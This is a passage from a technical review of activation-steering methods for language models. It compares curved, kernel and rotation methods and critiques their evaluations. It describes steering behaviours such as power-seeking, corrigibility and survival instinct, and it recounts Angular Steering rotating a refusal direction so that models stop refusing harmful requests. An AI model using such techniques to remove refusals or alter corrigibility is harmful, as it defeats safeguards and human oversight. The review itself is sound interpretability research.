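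E = Σₜ min_q ( −log Σᵢ √(pᵢ(t)·qᵢ) ),

where p(t) is the output at point t on the path and q ranges over the behaviour manifold. The inner sum is the overlap between two distributions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no outcome in common. A lower energy means that the outputs stayed closer to the behaviour manifold. The last two columns of the table belong to the reverse test described further down.

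| Task | Questions | Energy, straight path | Energy, curved path | R², recovered path | R², straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 84 | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 48 | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 909 | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The curved path had lower energy on all four tasks, by a factor of 2.8 on average. The energy is a sum over 50 points, so dividing it by 50 makes its size easier to judge. For weekdays, the typical overlap with the nearest point of the behaviour manifold was 98% on the straight path and 99% on the curved one. For ages, it was 76% and 90%.

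The average obscures how the model's predictions changed along each path. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-neighbouring days, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the midpoint, tokens unrelated to the task sometimes had more probability than any single answer. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the weekday experiment, describes these effects as noisy and off-target.

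To gauge how much a jump adds to the energy, suppose that the natural output for each day puts all the probability on that day. An even split between Monday and Thursday then has an overlap of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with the nearest point of the behaviour manifold and adds 0.35 to the energy. The straight path's total on weekdays is 0.93, which is less than three such points would add.

An even split between Monday and Tuesday would add nothing to the score, because the behaviour manifold runs between neighbouring days. But that part of the curve is interpolated, and the score doesn't measure whether any prompt produces such an output. The score therefore favours blends of neighbouring days, which one would also expect from a path that runs from one centroid to the next.

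The score can also penalise natural outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B about days up to 20 steps ahead and computed separate centroids for small and large steps. The centroids formed circles stacked roughly into a cylinder. Moving around any of the first three circles kept the days in order, and the model's predictions were less certain on circles for larger steps. So the natural outputs for weekdays cover at least a surface, and a score based on a single curve counts ordinary uncertainty as a departure from that curve.

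According to the paper's appendix, the methods also differ in how much of the activation they replace. The straight method replaced the prompt's whole activation, whereas the curved method replaced only its 64 main components and kept the rest. The part it kept could matter on ages, which has 909 questions, but should make no difference on weekdays or letters. Those tasks have 49 and 48 questions, so all the variation between their activations fits within 64 dimensions, and the part outside is the same for every question.

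### From outputs back to activations

For the reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the behaviour manifold, for example from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would produce it. They started from the straight line between the two centroids and adjusted ten control points of a flexible curve until the outputs at 20 positions matched their targets as closely as possible. The search used only the first 32 components and no information about the centroids in between.

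They then measured how closely the recovered path followed the spline. Their R² is 1 when every recovered point lies on the spline and falls as the points move away from it. On weekdays it was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line, and the recovered path was also closer to the spline than the straight line was on the other three tasks. The weekday task has only eight output probabilities, which leave most of the 32 coordinates undetermined, so the search could have found a quite different path with the same outputs. It came near the natural activations instead, which is better evidence for the curve than the energy scores are.

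Two details make the agreement look better than it is. The R² counts only directions in which the spline extends, so it doesn't fall when a recovered path deviates in other directions. And on months, letters and ages, the search included a small penalty on activation vectors whose length differed from a linear interpolation between the lengths of the two end points. Vectors along a straight line between the end points are shorter than this unless the end points lie in the same direction, so the penalty itself pushes the path off the straight line. The weekday search had no such penalty, so its result is the cleanest of the four.

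Wurgaft and colleagues added the penalty to keep the search from entering a "shortcut" region of activations with very large norms. If such shortcuts exist, unnatural activations can produce a natural sequence of outputs.

### Words on a grid and a car in a valley

Days and letters appear in a fixed order throughout a model's training data. To test an order that the model could learn only from the prompt, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned ordinary nouns such as "film" and "rain" to the 25 positions of a 5 × 5 grid. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B a random walk of 2,048 words, in which each word neighbours the one before it on the grid. Once the prompt contains enough of the walk, the model predicts neighbours of the current word, and the centroids for the 25 words form a domed sheet.

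The researchers fitted a smooth surface through the centroids, using each word's row and column as coordinates. Changing one coordinate moved the predictions along the rows and left the column nearly unchanged, and changing the other did the reverse. Along straight paths, the predictions again jumped from one end to the other. A 9 × 9 cylinder gave similar results. These results rule out that the method works only for sequences the model has memorised. They don't show that one could discover the right coordinates for an unfamiliar concept, because the researchers supplied the rows and columns.

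The last test used a small network that the researchers had trained to predict the next video frame of a car rolling in a valley. They moved the network's 64-number encoding of a frame from one car position to another, along either the curve or a straight line. Along the curve, the decoded frames showed the car travelling smoothly up the hill. Along the straight line, the car became blurred or its position became ambiguous, and then it jumped to its destination.

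Those frames are direct evidence that the straight path passes through states the network renders badly. The accompanying measurements are weaker evidence. The network doesn't output probabilities for positions, so Wurgaft and colleagues calculated them from the distance between the encoding and each position's centroid. An encoding far from the curve therefore gets an unusual "output" almost by definition, whatever image the network produces from it.

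### Output distances in place of labels

Fitting a spline requires a label for every prompt and, for letters and ages, an order for the centroids. Oozeer and colleagues replace both with distances between the model's outputs. Their encoder learns to place two prompts close together if the Hellinger distance between their outputs is small, even if neither prompt is labelled with the correct day. The researchers only have to supply the list of possible answers.

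To find a path between two activations, they start with a straight line of 50 steps and move the interior points to reduce the length

L = Σₖ √( ‖JΔₖ‖² + ε‖Δₖ‖² ),

where Δₖ is the k-th step, J is the encoder's Jacobian at that point and ε is a small constant. Steps that change the encoding, and so presumably the output, count as long. The end points stay fixed at two centroids, so the evaluation still uses labels.

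They tested the method on the same four kinds of task with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, again at layer 28. Their energy score is an integral along the path instead of a sum, so its values are not comparable with those of Wurgaft and colleagues. The last two rows of the table show how many of the expected intermediate answers were the most probable token at some point on the path.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
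|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Energy, spline | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Energy, encoder | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
| Target's probability at the end, straight line or spline | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Target's probability at the end, encoder | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| Intermediate answers visited, spline | 37% | 82% | 59% | 95% |
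| Intermediate answers visited, encoder | 63% | 50% | 28% | 14% |

The encoder's paths had 12 times less energy on weekdays, and 2.4 times less on months, than the paths from the better of the other two methods. On letters and ages, the encoder's paths had more energy than those from either method. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the other methods do well on letters and ages because they barely move the model, so the outputs stay close to natural ones. The encoder gave the target more probability than the other two methods did on every task.

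That last advantage can't come from the geometry, because the encoder's path and the straight line both end at the target centroid. It comes from how the researchers inserted the activations. They replaced 64 components for the straight line and the spline, but all 4,096 numbers for the encoder, and they acknowledge that this makes the comparison unequal. They also trained encoders restricted to 64 components, with several training targets and settings, and in all 22 finished tests these performed about the same as the straight line.

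The spline's energy is also nearly the same as the straight line's here, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues found a large difference. This is weak evidence against their result, because neither method reliably steered the model to the target day. Even at the end of the path, the target day was the most probable token for only 29% of pairs.

The experiment needed one more control, a straight line that replaces the whole activation. Oozeer and colleagues list this as a next step, but it matters more than they suggest, because the search for the encoder's path starts from that line. On weekdays, they also ran the search with the actual pullback metric, computed through the model's last layers. The two paths differed by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the end points, which they take as proof that the encoder is a good substitute for the metric. But the paths would also agree if both searches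 had hardly moved from the straight line they started from. In that case, the low energy on weekdays and months would be evidence for linear steering.

### When the route matters

A curve is most useful for steering to values that have no labelled examples. If a value has examples, one can insert its centroid directly, so getting the model to answer "Thursday" doesn't require a path. The same applies to values in between that have examples. The splines of Wurgaft and colleagues pass through every centroid in the task, so their results don't show how well a curve works for values without examples. To test this, one could leave out every third age when fitting the spline and then steer to the missing ages.

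The results also do not show what is wrong with the middle of a straight path. On the circle of weekdays, the chord differs from the arc in its distance from the centre and in how fast it moves around the circle. Pushing each point of the chord outwards onto the circle would correct only the distance. Gupta and colleagues' steering method allows this kind of test because they can set the distance from the ring's centre separately from the position around it.

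Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that brittle, incoherent and off-target steering results from assuming a flat geometry when the real one is curved, which is more than these tasks can establish. Anti-steering could hardly appear in their experiments, because they replace the activation, so every prompt ends up at practically the same point. They also intervene at one position, four layers before the output, and examine only the next token. This can show whether "Wednesday" comes after "Tuesday", but not whether a long answer stays fluent or follows its instructions.

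In these language tasks, the possible answers are the values of the concept itself, so their order shows what the path should be. Wurgaft and colleagues name refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as concepts still to test. For those, nobody knows in advance which intermediate states a correct path should pass through.

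## Tests on personality and other behaviours whose shape is unknown

Behaviours such as rudeness and power-seeking have no agreed order, unlike the days of the week. Researchers who want to steer them along a curve have to estimate the curve from the activations themselves, and can judge the result only by how the model behaves. Three groups tried this in 2026, and their methods mostly did better than a fixed steering vector. However, two of the methods also choose a different edit for each activation, which could help even if the natural activations lay on a flat surface.

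### Curveball steering

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, transform activations so that a straight move in the transformed space becomes a curved one in the original space. They use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two vectors are:

k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)^p, with p = 2 or 3.

For p = 2, this equals the dot product of two much longer vectors, which contain every coordinate and every product of two coordinates, suitably weighted. An activation in Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 numbers, so its longer vector has about 2.1 million. The kernel gives the dot products without computing these vectors. Kernel PCA then finds the directions in the longer space along which the training activations vary most, and Curveball keeps 20 of them.

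Write φ(h) for the 20 coordinates of an activation h. Averaging them over examples with the behaviour and over examples without it gives two centroids, and ẑ is the unit vector from the second centroid to the first. For each token the model generates, Curveball shifts the coordinates to φ(h) + αẑ and converts the result back into an activation. An exact conversion rarely exists, so φ⁻¹ below stands for an approximate one. The 20 coordinates also miss part of the activation, and Curveball restores this residual at the end:

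h ← φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αẑ) + [h − φ⁻¹(φ(h))].

Curveball therefore adds a displacement, as ordinary steering does, but one whose length and direction depend on h. Restoring the residual protects information unrelated to the behaviour. It also keeps the activation at about the same distance from the fitted surface as before.

Applied to single numbers, the kernel with p = 2 and γ = 1 turns a number x into the list (√2x, x²), leaving out a constant. The numbers 1 and 3 become (1.41, 1) and (4.24, 9), and the point halfway between these lists is (2.83, 5). No number has that list, because x would have to be 2 for the first entry and 2.24 for the second. The number with the closest list is 2.21. A small step of fixed length in the direction from the first list to the second moves a number near 1 about 2.4 times as far as a number near 3. Since numbers lie on a straight line, the uneven steps come from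 the kernel and not from any curve in the data.

### Spheres of rising curvature

Raval and colleagues first tested Curveball on artificial data. They placed two classes on separate patches of a sphere of radius 10/κ, mapped the sphere into 512 dimensions and added a little noise. They varied κ from 0.1 to 20 and the steering strength from 0 to 20. Below κ = 2, Curveball and linear steering did about equally well. Above κ = 10, Curveball's end points were about three times closer to the training data than those of linear steering. Across all conditions, Curveball came roughly as close to the target centroid as linear steering, or closer, 73% of the time.

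This design changes the curvature and the relative size of the push at the same time. As κ rises from 0.1 to 20, the sphere shrinks by a factor of 200 but the range of strengths stays the same, so a push of any given length becomes 200 times as long relative to the data. A fixed push would also overshoot on two flat patches that shrank in the same way, so the experiment needed flat patches as a control.

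The distance score, which is the average distance from the steered point to its nearest training points, also favours Curveball by construction. On the spheres, φ⁻¹ takes an average of training points, weighted towards those whose kernel coordinates are closest to the target. Apart from the restored residual, the result stays within the region that the training points enclose, however strong the steering, while a straight push can go any distance. For language models, Raval and colleagues describe a different inverse, based on kernel ridge regression, which can extrapolate beyond its training examples. The sphere results therefore don't show that Curveball keeps a language model's activations near natural ones.

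### Results on Llama and Phi

The language-model tests measured four behaviours with multiple-choice questions and four traits with open-ended answers. The linear baseline was the usual difference of means. For the behaviours, the table gives the largest rise in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points. For the traits, it gives the rise in a judge model's score out of 100.

| | Llama 3.2 1B, linear | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball | Phi 3.5 Mini, linear | Phi 3.5 Mini, Curveball |
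|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |

Curveball outperformed linear steering in seven of the eight comparisons on behaviours but in only three of the eight on traits, with one tie. On Llama, linear steering raised the trait scores by 49 points on average, while Curveball raised them by 28. The abstract's claim that Curveball "consistently outperforms" linear steering is therefore too strong.

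The linear steering results for behaviours on Phi are suspiciously weak. The same method raised trait scores on that model by 61 to 90 points, so it can change what Phi writes. The multiple-choice tests may have used too narrow a range of steering strengths or an unsuitable vector.

Raval and colleagues did not score fluency, relevance or performance on other tasks. The judge rated only how strongly an answer showed the trait, so a rude answer that ignores the question could still get full marks. The study therefore doesn't address lost fluency and off-target effects, two of the failures that motivated curved steering. The training examples also confound each trait with length, because the model that wrote them was told to make neutral answers short and bare, and the other answers elaborate and full of the trait.

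### Adapting to the activation

Raval and colleagues attribute Curveball's success to its ability to adapt. They divided Llama's activations for the non-corrigible answers into clusters and computed a separate steering vector for each. These vectors were far from the global one and themselves formed clusters. Curveball's small displacements also had several preferred directions, as measured by their cosines with the global vector.

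Curveball's step size also varied. On self-awareness, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, it tended to take longer steps when an activation was farther from its paired example with the behaviour, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.54. On corrigibility, the only behaviour on which Curveball did worse than linear steering in Llama, the correlation was −0.42. For the four traits, the correlations were between 0 and 0.14. These results support the idea that it helps to choose a suitable step size for each input, but a method could do that without a curved manifold.

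The answer letters may be a simpler explanation for the clusters. The researchers shuffled the multiple-choice options, so half the non-corrigible answers should be A and half B. As in the earlier example that mixed a behaviour with its answer letter, the two halves would have different steering vectors even if all the features were flat. This explanation fits Raval and colleagues' observation that the clustering is clearer for behaviours than for traits, since the trait answers have no letters.

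An edit that switched the model's answer to the other letter could produce a large gain. Corrigibility on Phi rose by 93.4 points, which is possible only if the matching answer had a probability below 7% before steering. Reversing nearly every answer would have a similar effect without making the model more corrigible in any general sense. This explanation is speculative, but an easy test would be to check whether the same intervention also reverses answers to unrelated multiple-choice questions.

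### The distortion ratio

Raval and colleagues also tried to measure curvature directly, by training variational autoencoders on a language model's activations for four behaviours. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an activation into a short latent code z, and a decoder f, which turns the code back into an activation. The researchers used the decoder's pullback metric, so a latent step is as long as the move it causes in the decoded activation. For 500 random pairs per behaviour, they computed

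R = (geodesic length from z₁ to z₂) / ‖z₁ − z₂‖.

They found that R was well above 1 for many pairs and that its distribution differed between behaviours. They concluded that activation space is not flat and that the linear representation hypothesis fails.

But scale alone can move R away from 1. The geodesic length is in activation units and the straight distance is in latent-code units, and the appendix doesn't mention any rescaling to make them comparable. For example, suppose the decoder is perfectly flat, with f(z) = sWz, where W has perpendicular unit columns. Every step in the latent space then moves the activation s times as far, so R = s for every pair. Training pushes the codes towards a standard normal distribution, which has a spread of 1 in each direction. If the activations have a spread of about 5, a flat decoder needs s ≈ 5 to match it, so R will also be about 5.

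A flat decoder can also produce a range of R values. If it stretches one latent direction by a factor of 2 and another by a factor of 8, R is anywhere from 2 to 8, depending on the direction from z₁ to z₂. Behaviours whose activations have different spreads will also have different ratios. *Latent Space Cartography* (2019) points out that training a generative model naturally stretches some parts of its latent space and compresses others. Some of the distortion may therefore come from the autoencoder.

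The straight distance in the denominator depends on the training run as well as the data. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of model several times on gene-activity data and found that straight distances between latent codes changed considerably from run to run. They also proved that, under fairly mild conditions, geodesic lengths are the same for any two models that fit the same distribution.

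Raval and colleagues trained several autoencoders independently and averaged their metrics at the same code z. This is another problem, because z can represent a different activation in each autoencoder.

A better ratio would divide the geodesic length by ‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖, the straight distance between the decoded activations. With a single decoder, and without the small constant that the researchers add to the metric, this ratio is exactly 1 if the decoder is flat, however much it stretches the space. For comparison, the shortest arc between two points on a sphere of any size is at most π/2 ≈ 1.57 times as long as the chord.

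### A graph of 2,000 personas

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) used 1,500 short persona descriptions, such as "a conflict-averse pediatrician", and 500 literary characters as system prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The models answered 40 questions about everyday situations as each persona. To get one vector per persona, the researchers averaged the activations at the end of its answers and subtracted the average without a persona. Locally, these vectors varied mainly in 15 to 23 dimensions.

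They then joined each persona to its nearest neighbours in a graph. To measure the length of a link, they looked at how the neighbours of persona i vary. If v_a is the a-th direction of greatest variation and λ_a is the variance along it, the local metric is

G_i = Σ_a v_a v_aᵀ / (λ_a + ε),

with ε a small constant. A step along a direction with variance 4 counts as half its ordinary length, and a step along one with variance ¼ counts as twice its length. Moves that are common among personas are therefore cheap and rare ones are expensive. The geodesic distance between two personas is the length of the shortest route through the graph.

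Xu, Xu and Wu tested whether this distance reflects how the personas behave. They measured how similarly the personas answered 150 further questions and used the results to build 10,000 triplets, each with an anchor persona, one that behaves similarly to it and one that behaves very differently. A distance is consistent with a triplet if it puts the similar persona closer to the anchor than the different one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The table separates two changes to the ordinary distance: rescaling the directions and following the graph.

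| Distance between activations | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Straight line, rescaled directions | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Graph, ordinary lengths | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Graph, rescaled directions | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

On Llama, rescaling alone adds 2.2 points, the graph alone adds 3.7, and both together add 6.1. Xu, Xu and Wu read the table's rows as successive steps and so attribute only 1 to 1.5 points to the graph. But the third row doesn't include the rescaling from the second, so the difference between those rows doesn't measure the graph's effect.

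Another of their experiments splits the improvement differently. They kept the graph but replaced the local metric with ordinary distance. This appears to be the method in the third row of the table, and the steering scores on Llama are identical, but they report a consistency of 63.8% on Llama, 2 points below the table's figure. On that number, the graph alone adds only 1.7 points and rescaling adds another 4.4. The total improvement of about 6 points looks solid, but how much comes from each source is unclear.

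An improvement from using the graph also does not establish curvature. If personas form separate groups in a flat space, routes through the graph still bend around the gaps. Xu, Xu and Wu offer a second kind of evidence, Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which compares the distance between two points with the distance between their neighbourhoods. They found positive curvature among professions such as teachers and doctors and negative curvature among fictional characters, even when they compared only regions of similar density. But tight groups with sparse links between them can produce the same pattern in a flat space.

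A flat control would help here too. The researchers checked their procedure on two curved shapes, a rolled-up sheet and a sphere, where its distances had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.94 with the true ones. Running it on 2,000 points from a flat distribution with the same groups and spreads would show how much apparent curvature it produces when there is none.

### Steering between personas

To steer from one persona to another, Xu, Xu and Wu smooth the shortest route into a curve γ(t) and take 10 points along it. For each point, they add a vector to the activation in the direction of γ(t). The length of this added vector changes evenly from the first persona vector's length to the second's. The linear baseline uses points on the straight line between the two persona vectors.

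The tests focused on 50 pairs whose ratio of geodesic to straight distance was in the top quarter. Coherence measures how similar the model's answers are across 20 turns of dialogue. Smoothness is the share of steps on which a personality score moves towards its target, so chance would give about 0.5. On Llama, switching from the straight path to the curved one raised coherence from 0.58 to 0.72 and smoothness from 0.52 to 0.69. The gap in coherence was widest halfway along the path, where the straight path scored 0.43 and the curved one 0.66. For pairs in the bottom quarter, the two methods did about equally well.

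One example steers the model from the pediatrician to a confrontational trial lawyer as it responds to a colleague's public criticism. Halfway along the straight path, the model both welcomed and attacked the criticism in the same answer. On the curved path, it acknowledged the valid points and proposed a meeting to present its evidence. Human raters also found the curved path more natural, giving it an average score of 3.82 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for the straight path. These ratings matter because a model that repeats itself would also score well on coherence.

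A third measure, manifold adherence, is less useful. It is based on the distance from each intermediate point to the nearest observed persona, and it favours the curved path because it uses the same geodesic distance that the path minimises. The formula for G_i also includes only the main local directions, so a step in any other direction has zero length, even if it leads off the manifold.

The choice of "high-deviation" pairs is also hard to interpret. Xu, Xu and Wu treat a ratio of 1 between geodesic and straight-line distance as a sign that the space is flat, but they scale only the geodesic distance by local variation. In a flat space with variance 4 in every direction, the ratio would be about ½. A high ratio may therefore mean only that two personas differ in a direction with little local variation, even if the space between them is flat.

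The length of the added vector explains little of the improvement. Averaging two persona vectors gives a shorter vector, which could weaken the steering midway along the straight path. Spherical interpolation avoids this by rotating one vector towards the other, but it reached only 0.60 for coherence and 0.55 for smoothness. The curved path reached 0.69 and 0.65 even without the length correction.

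Proximity to real personas may explain more. Using the route through the graph without smoothing it raised coherence to 0.67, almost two-thirds of the full gain, and smoothness to 0.58. A simple control would be to find the observed persona nearest to each point on the straight line and add that persona's vector. If this works as well as the curved path, the benefit comes from using plausible personas rather than from the route between them.

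At each stage of the path, the method adds the same vector to every prompt, so its gains, unlike Curveball's, can't come from adapting to the prompt. The gains are evidence for choosing fixed vectors more carefully when steering to intermediate personas, but they don't explain why one vector works on some prompts and fails on others.

### Kernelized Activation Steering

Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, use kernels in a different way. Given activations b₁, …, b_N with the behaviour and a₁, …, a_M without it, they define the score

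Π(h) = (1/N) Σ k(h, b_j) − (1/M) Σ k(h, a_i).

The score is high when h resembles the examples with the behaviour more than those without it. The method then moves h by a fixed distance η in the direction in which the score rises fastest:

h ← h + η ∇Π(h)/‖∇Π(h)‖.

If k(x, y) = x·y, the gradient is the ordinary difference of means. The default is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which makes each example with the behaviour attract h and each example without it repel h. Closer examples get more weight per unit of distance, but the weight falls fairly slowly with distance because σ is the median distance between examples. An example at that distance has a weight of 0.61, and one 20% closer has 0.73.

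The polynomial kernel (x·y + c)² gives a particularly simple edit. Its gradient is

∇Π(h) = 2(M_B − M_A)h + 2c(μ_B − μ_A),

where μ_A and μ_B are the two centroids and M_A and M_B are the averages of aaᵀ and bbᵀ. The second term is a steering vector, and the first makes the push depend on the activation through a single matrix. Suppose that the examples with the behaviour are at −1 and 1 on a line and those without it are at 0. The difference of means is zero, so a fixed vector does nothing. The gradient is 2h, which pushes positive numbers to the right and negative ones to the left, towards the nearer group. This example needs an edit that depends on the input, although everything in it lies on a straight line. In Abdullaev and colleagues' comparison of kernels, the polynomial kernel did nearly as well as the Gaussian one.

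The method was tested on six behaviours with Gemma 2 9B, using 50 multiple-choice questions for each. The system prompt discouraged the behaviour, encouraged it or was absent. The table shows how many percentage points higher the probability of the matching answer was with this method than with a difference-of-means vector.

| Behaviour | Discouraging prompt | No system prompt | Encouraging prompt |
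|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Corrigibility | 9.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Hallucination | 11.0 | 7.6 | 9.0 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 8.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Survival instinct | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sycophancy | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The main text reports only the results with the discouraging prompt, where the gains are largest. Hallucination is the only behaviour with a clear gain under all three prompts. Neither method had much effect on survival instinct or sycophancy.

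Abdullaev and colleagues measured side effects in a separate experiment on refusal, where their method changed behaviour at least as much as the fixed vector on all three models. The average score on five short benchmarks was 67.6 with their method and 62.9 with the vector on Qwen 2.5 7B, 66.1 and 62.2 on Gemma 2 9B, and 63.6 and 63.0 on Llama 3.1 8B. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better, was slightly lower with their method on Qwen and Gemma but rose from 6.43 to 6.81 on Llama. So the method seems to do less damage than a fixed vector on two of the models. The results don't include benchmark scores for the unsteered models, so the total damage is unknown.

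The same study retested Curveball. With the discouraging prompt, Curveball was slightly better than the fixed vector on corrigibility (35% against 34%) and immediate reward (51% against 50%), but much worse on hallucination (26% against 44%) and coordination (27% against 40%). In the refusal experiment, it had almost no effect at strengths that kept perplexity within the allowed limit. This is weak evidence against Curveball, because Abdullaev and colleagues fitted it to 256 activations in that experiment and the original study used 1,500 to 2,000, a difference they warn about. It does suggest that Curveball needs a lot of data.

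### Following a manifold or adapting to the input

Kernelized steering takes a single straight step from each activation rather than following a manifold, and in these experiments nothing pulled the end point back towards natural activations. Its gains over a fixed vector are therefore evidence that the best direction depends on the input, not that a curved path helps.

The exact shape of the data may not matter much either. Abdullaev and colleagues also tried a rougher version that approximates the kernel with 64 of the examples. It raised the probability of the corrigible answer to 52%, compared with 43% for the exact version, a difference almost as large as the exact version's gain over the fixed vector. On immediate reward, the rougher version was about 3 points worse.

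Curveball is harder to judge because it adapts to the input and is also designed to keep activations near a fitted surface. Its gains seem more likely to come from adaptation, since Raval and colleagues' own analysis supports that explanation and they never measured how close the steered activations stayed to natural ones in a language model. One could test this by averaging Curveball's displacements over many prompts and adding the average as a fixed vector. If the fixed vector works as well as Curveball, the advantage comes from a better average direction or strength. Swapping the displacements between prompts would be a stricter test, because it keeps their lengths and directions but applies each one to a prompt it wasn't computed for.

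Curveball also needs a comparison with flexible methods that have no manifold. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) provides a suitable one. It keeps the direction d fixed and computes the strength from the activation,

h ← h + (c·h + c₀)d,

with c and c₀ learned from data. *IDEEA* (2026) instead offers a choice of directions and can select the one that belongs to the nearest cluster. If either method matched Curveball with the same training examples and the same search over strengths, the polynomial surface would be unnecessary.

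The opposite experiment would keep the manifold but remove the flexibility by steering with a fixed vector. After adding the vector, one could move the activation to the nearest point on a surface fitted to natural activations, then restore its original residual. If leaving the surface causes the damage, this correction should improve fluency without weakening the intended effect. The comparison should use strengths that change the behaviour equally and measure distance from natural activations with held-out examples and a metric that neither method used to choose its edit.

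## Rotating activations and moving them with learned flows

Curveball needs a fitted surface and many examples for every behaviour. Rotation methods, which keep an activation's length and change only its direction, assume much less about where natural activations lie. Flow methods move each activation in several small steps, following a rule learned from data. Both have beaten fixed steering vectors on benchmarks, but the gains don't seem to come mainly from staying close to natural activations.

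### Length under addition and rotation

If μ is a unit vector, adding λμ to an activation h gives

‖h + λμ‖² = ‖h‖² + 2λ μ·h + λ².

The new length therefore depends on the direction of h. For example, if μ = (1, 0) and λ = 6, addition turns (6, 8) into (12, 8) and (−6, 8) into (0, 8). Both activations start with length 10, but the first ends with length 14.4 and the second with length 8.

Rotation follows a great circle, the shortest path between two points on a sphere. If ĥ is h divided by its length and θ is the angle between ĥ and μ, going a fraction t of the way gives

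h ← ‖h‖ · [sin((1 − t)θ) ĥ + sin(tθ) μ] / sin θ.

With t = ½, the two activations become (8.9, 4.5) and (4.5, 8.9), both still of length 10. Rotation changes the second coordinate, which addition left at 8. In a real model, that coordinate stands for everything in the activation except its component along μ. At t = 1 the second coordinate is zero, and every activation points along μ.

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, argue that an activation's direction carries the information, since attention and MLP blocks rescale their inputs. But this rescaling also means that when adding a steering vector changes an activation's length, the change in length doesn't directly affect a block's output. Length still has an indirect effect, because adding the same block output changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one.

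### Spherical Steering

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, rotate activations towards the difference of means between correct and incorrect answers. A gate chooses t for each activation. It computes

δ = −tanh(κ μ·ĥ),

where κ sets how sharply the gate responds. If δ is below a threshold β, the activation stays as it is. Otherwise t = t_max(δ − β)/(1 − β), so activations that point away from the correct answers turn the most.

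The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average multiple-choice score was 38.2% without steering, 40.5% with ordinary addition and 53.2% with rotation. On Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the scores were 39.2%, 43.2% and 51.6%, in the same order. Free-form answers were scored by multiplying the share that were truthful by the share that were informative. Rotation raised this score from 48.2% to 54.6% on Llama and from 74.4% to 77.8% on Qwen. Addition raised it to 49.7% on Llama but lowered it to 68.0% on Qwen. Over six multiple-choice benchmarks, Llama averaged 63.9% without steering, 65.7% with addition and 72.0% with rotation.

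Multiple-choice scores can rise even when steering makes a model's answers less informative. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, raising t_max from 0.5 to 1 increased accuracy on one TruthfulQA measure from 34% to 46%, but the share of informative answers fell from 92% to 12%. One would expect this if strong rotation erases the rest of the activation.

These results compare gated rotation with ungated addition. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which reran one of its experiments with the gated rotation, warns that some of its own results don't separate the effect of the geometry from that of the gate. You et al. ran rotation without the gate on Llama. Ungated rotation scored 8 to 10 points higher than addition on multiple choice at a similar loss of effective rank, which measures how many directions the activations spread over. But ungated rotation still adapts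 to the input, because it turns each activation by a fraction of its angle to the target. In the example above, one activation turned by 27° and the other by 63°.

### Rotation within a plane

Vu and Nguyen's method rotates only the part of the activation that lies in a fixed plane. If P projects onto the plane and b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular unit vectors in it, the edit is

h ← h − Ph + ‖Ph‖(b₁ cos φ + b₂ sin φ).

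This sets the angle within the plane to φ and leaves everything outside the plane unchanged. b₁ is a refusal direction, and b₂ comes from how that direction varies between layers. The researchers apply the edit to the rescaled input of every attention and MLP block.

They tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 104 harmful requests, setting the angle φ in 10-degree steps around the circle. The models refused most on one arc and least on the opposite arc, with the weakest effect on Gemma 2 9B. Rotating in a random plane had little or no effect on five of the six models. This is good evidence that the choice of plane matters, but it doesn't show that natural activations lie on a circle, because the method produces the circle by rotating them.

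The main experiments rotated only activations with a positive component along the refusal direction. Accuracy on six short benchmarks then stayed close to normal around the circle, except that Qwen 2.5 3B did worse between 160° and 280°. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, which gives a standard error of up to 5 points, so small losses could go unnoticed. When the researchers rotated every activation instead, the 7B to 14B models stayed coherent, but the two 3B models often wrote incoherent text even though their activations had exactly the right length.

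### Testing length separately

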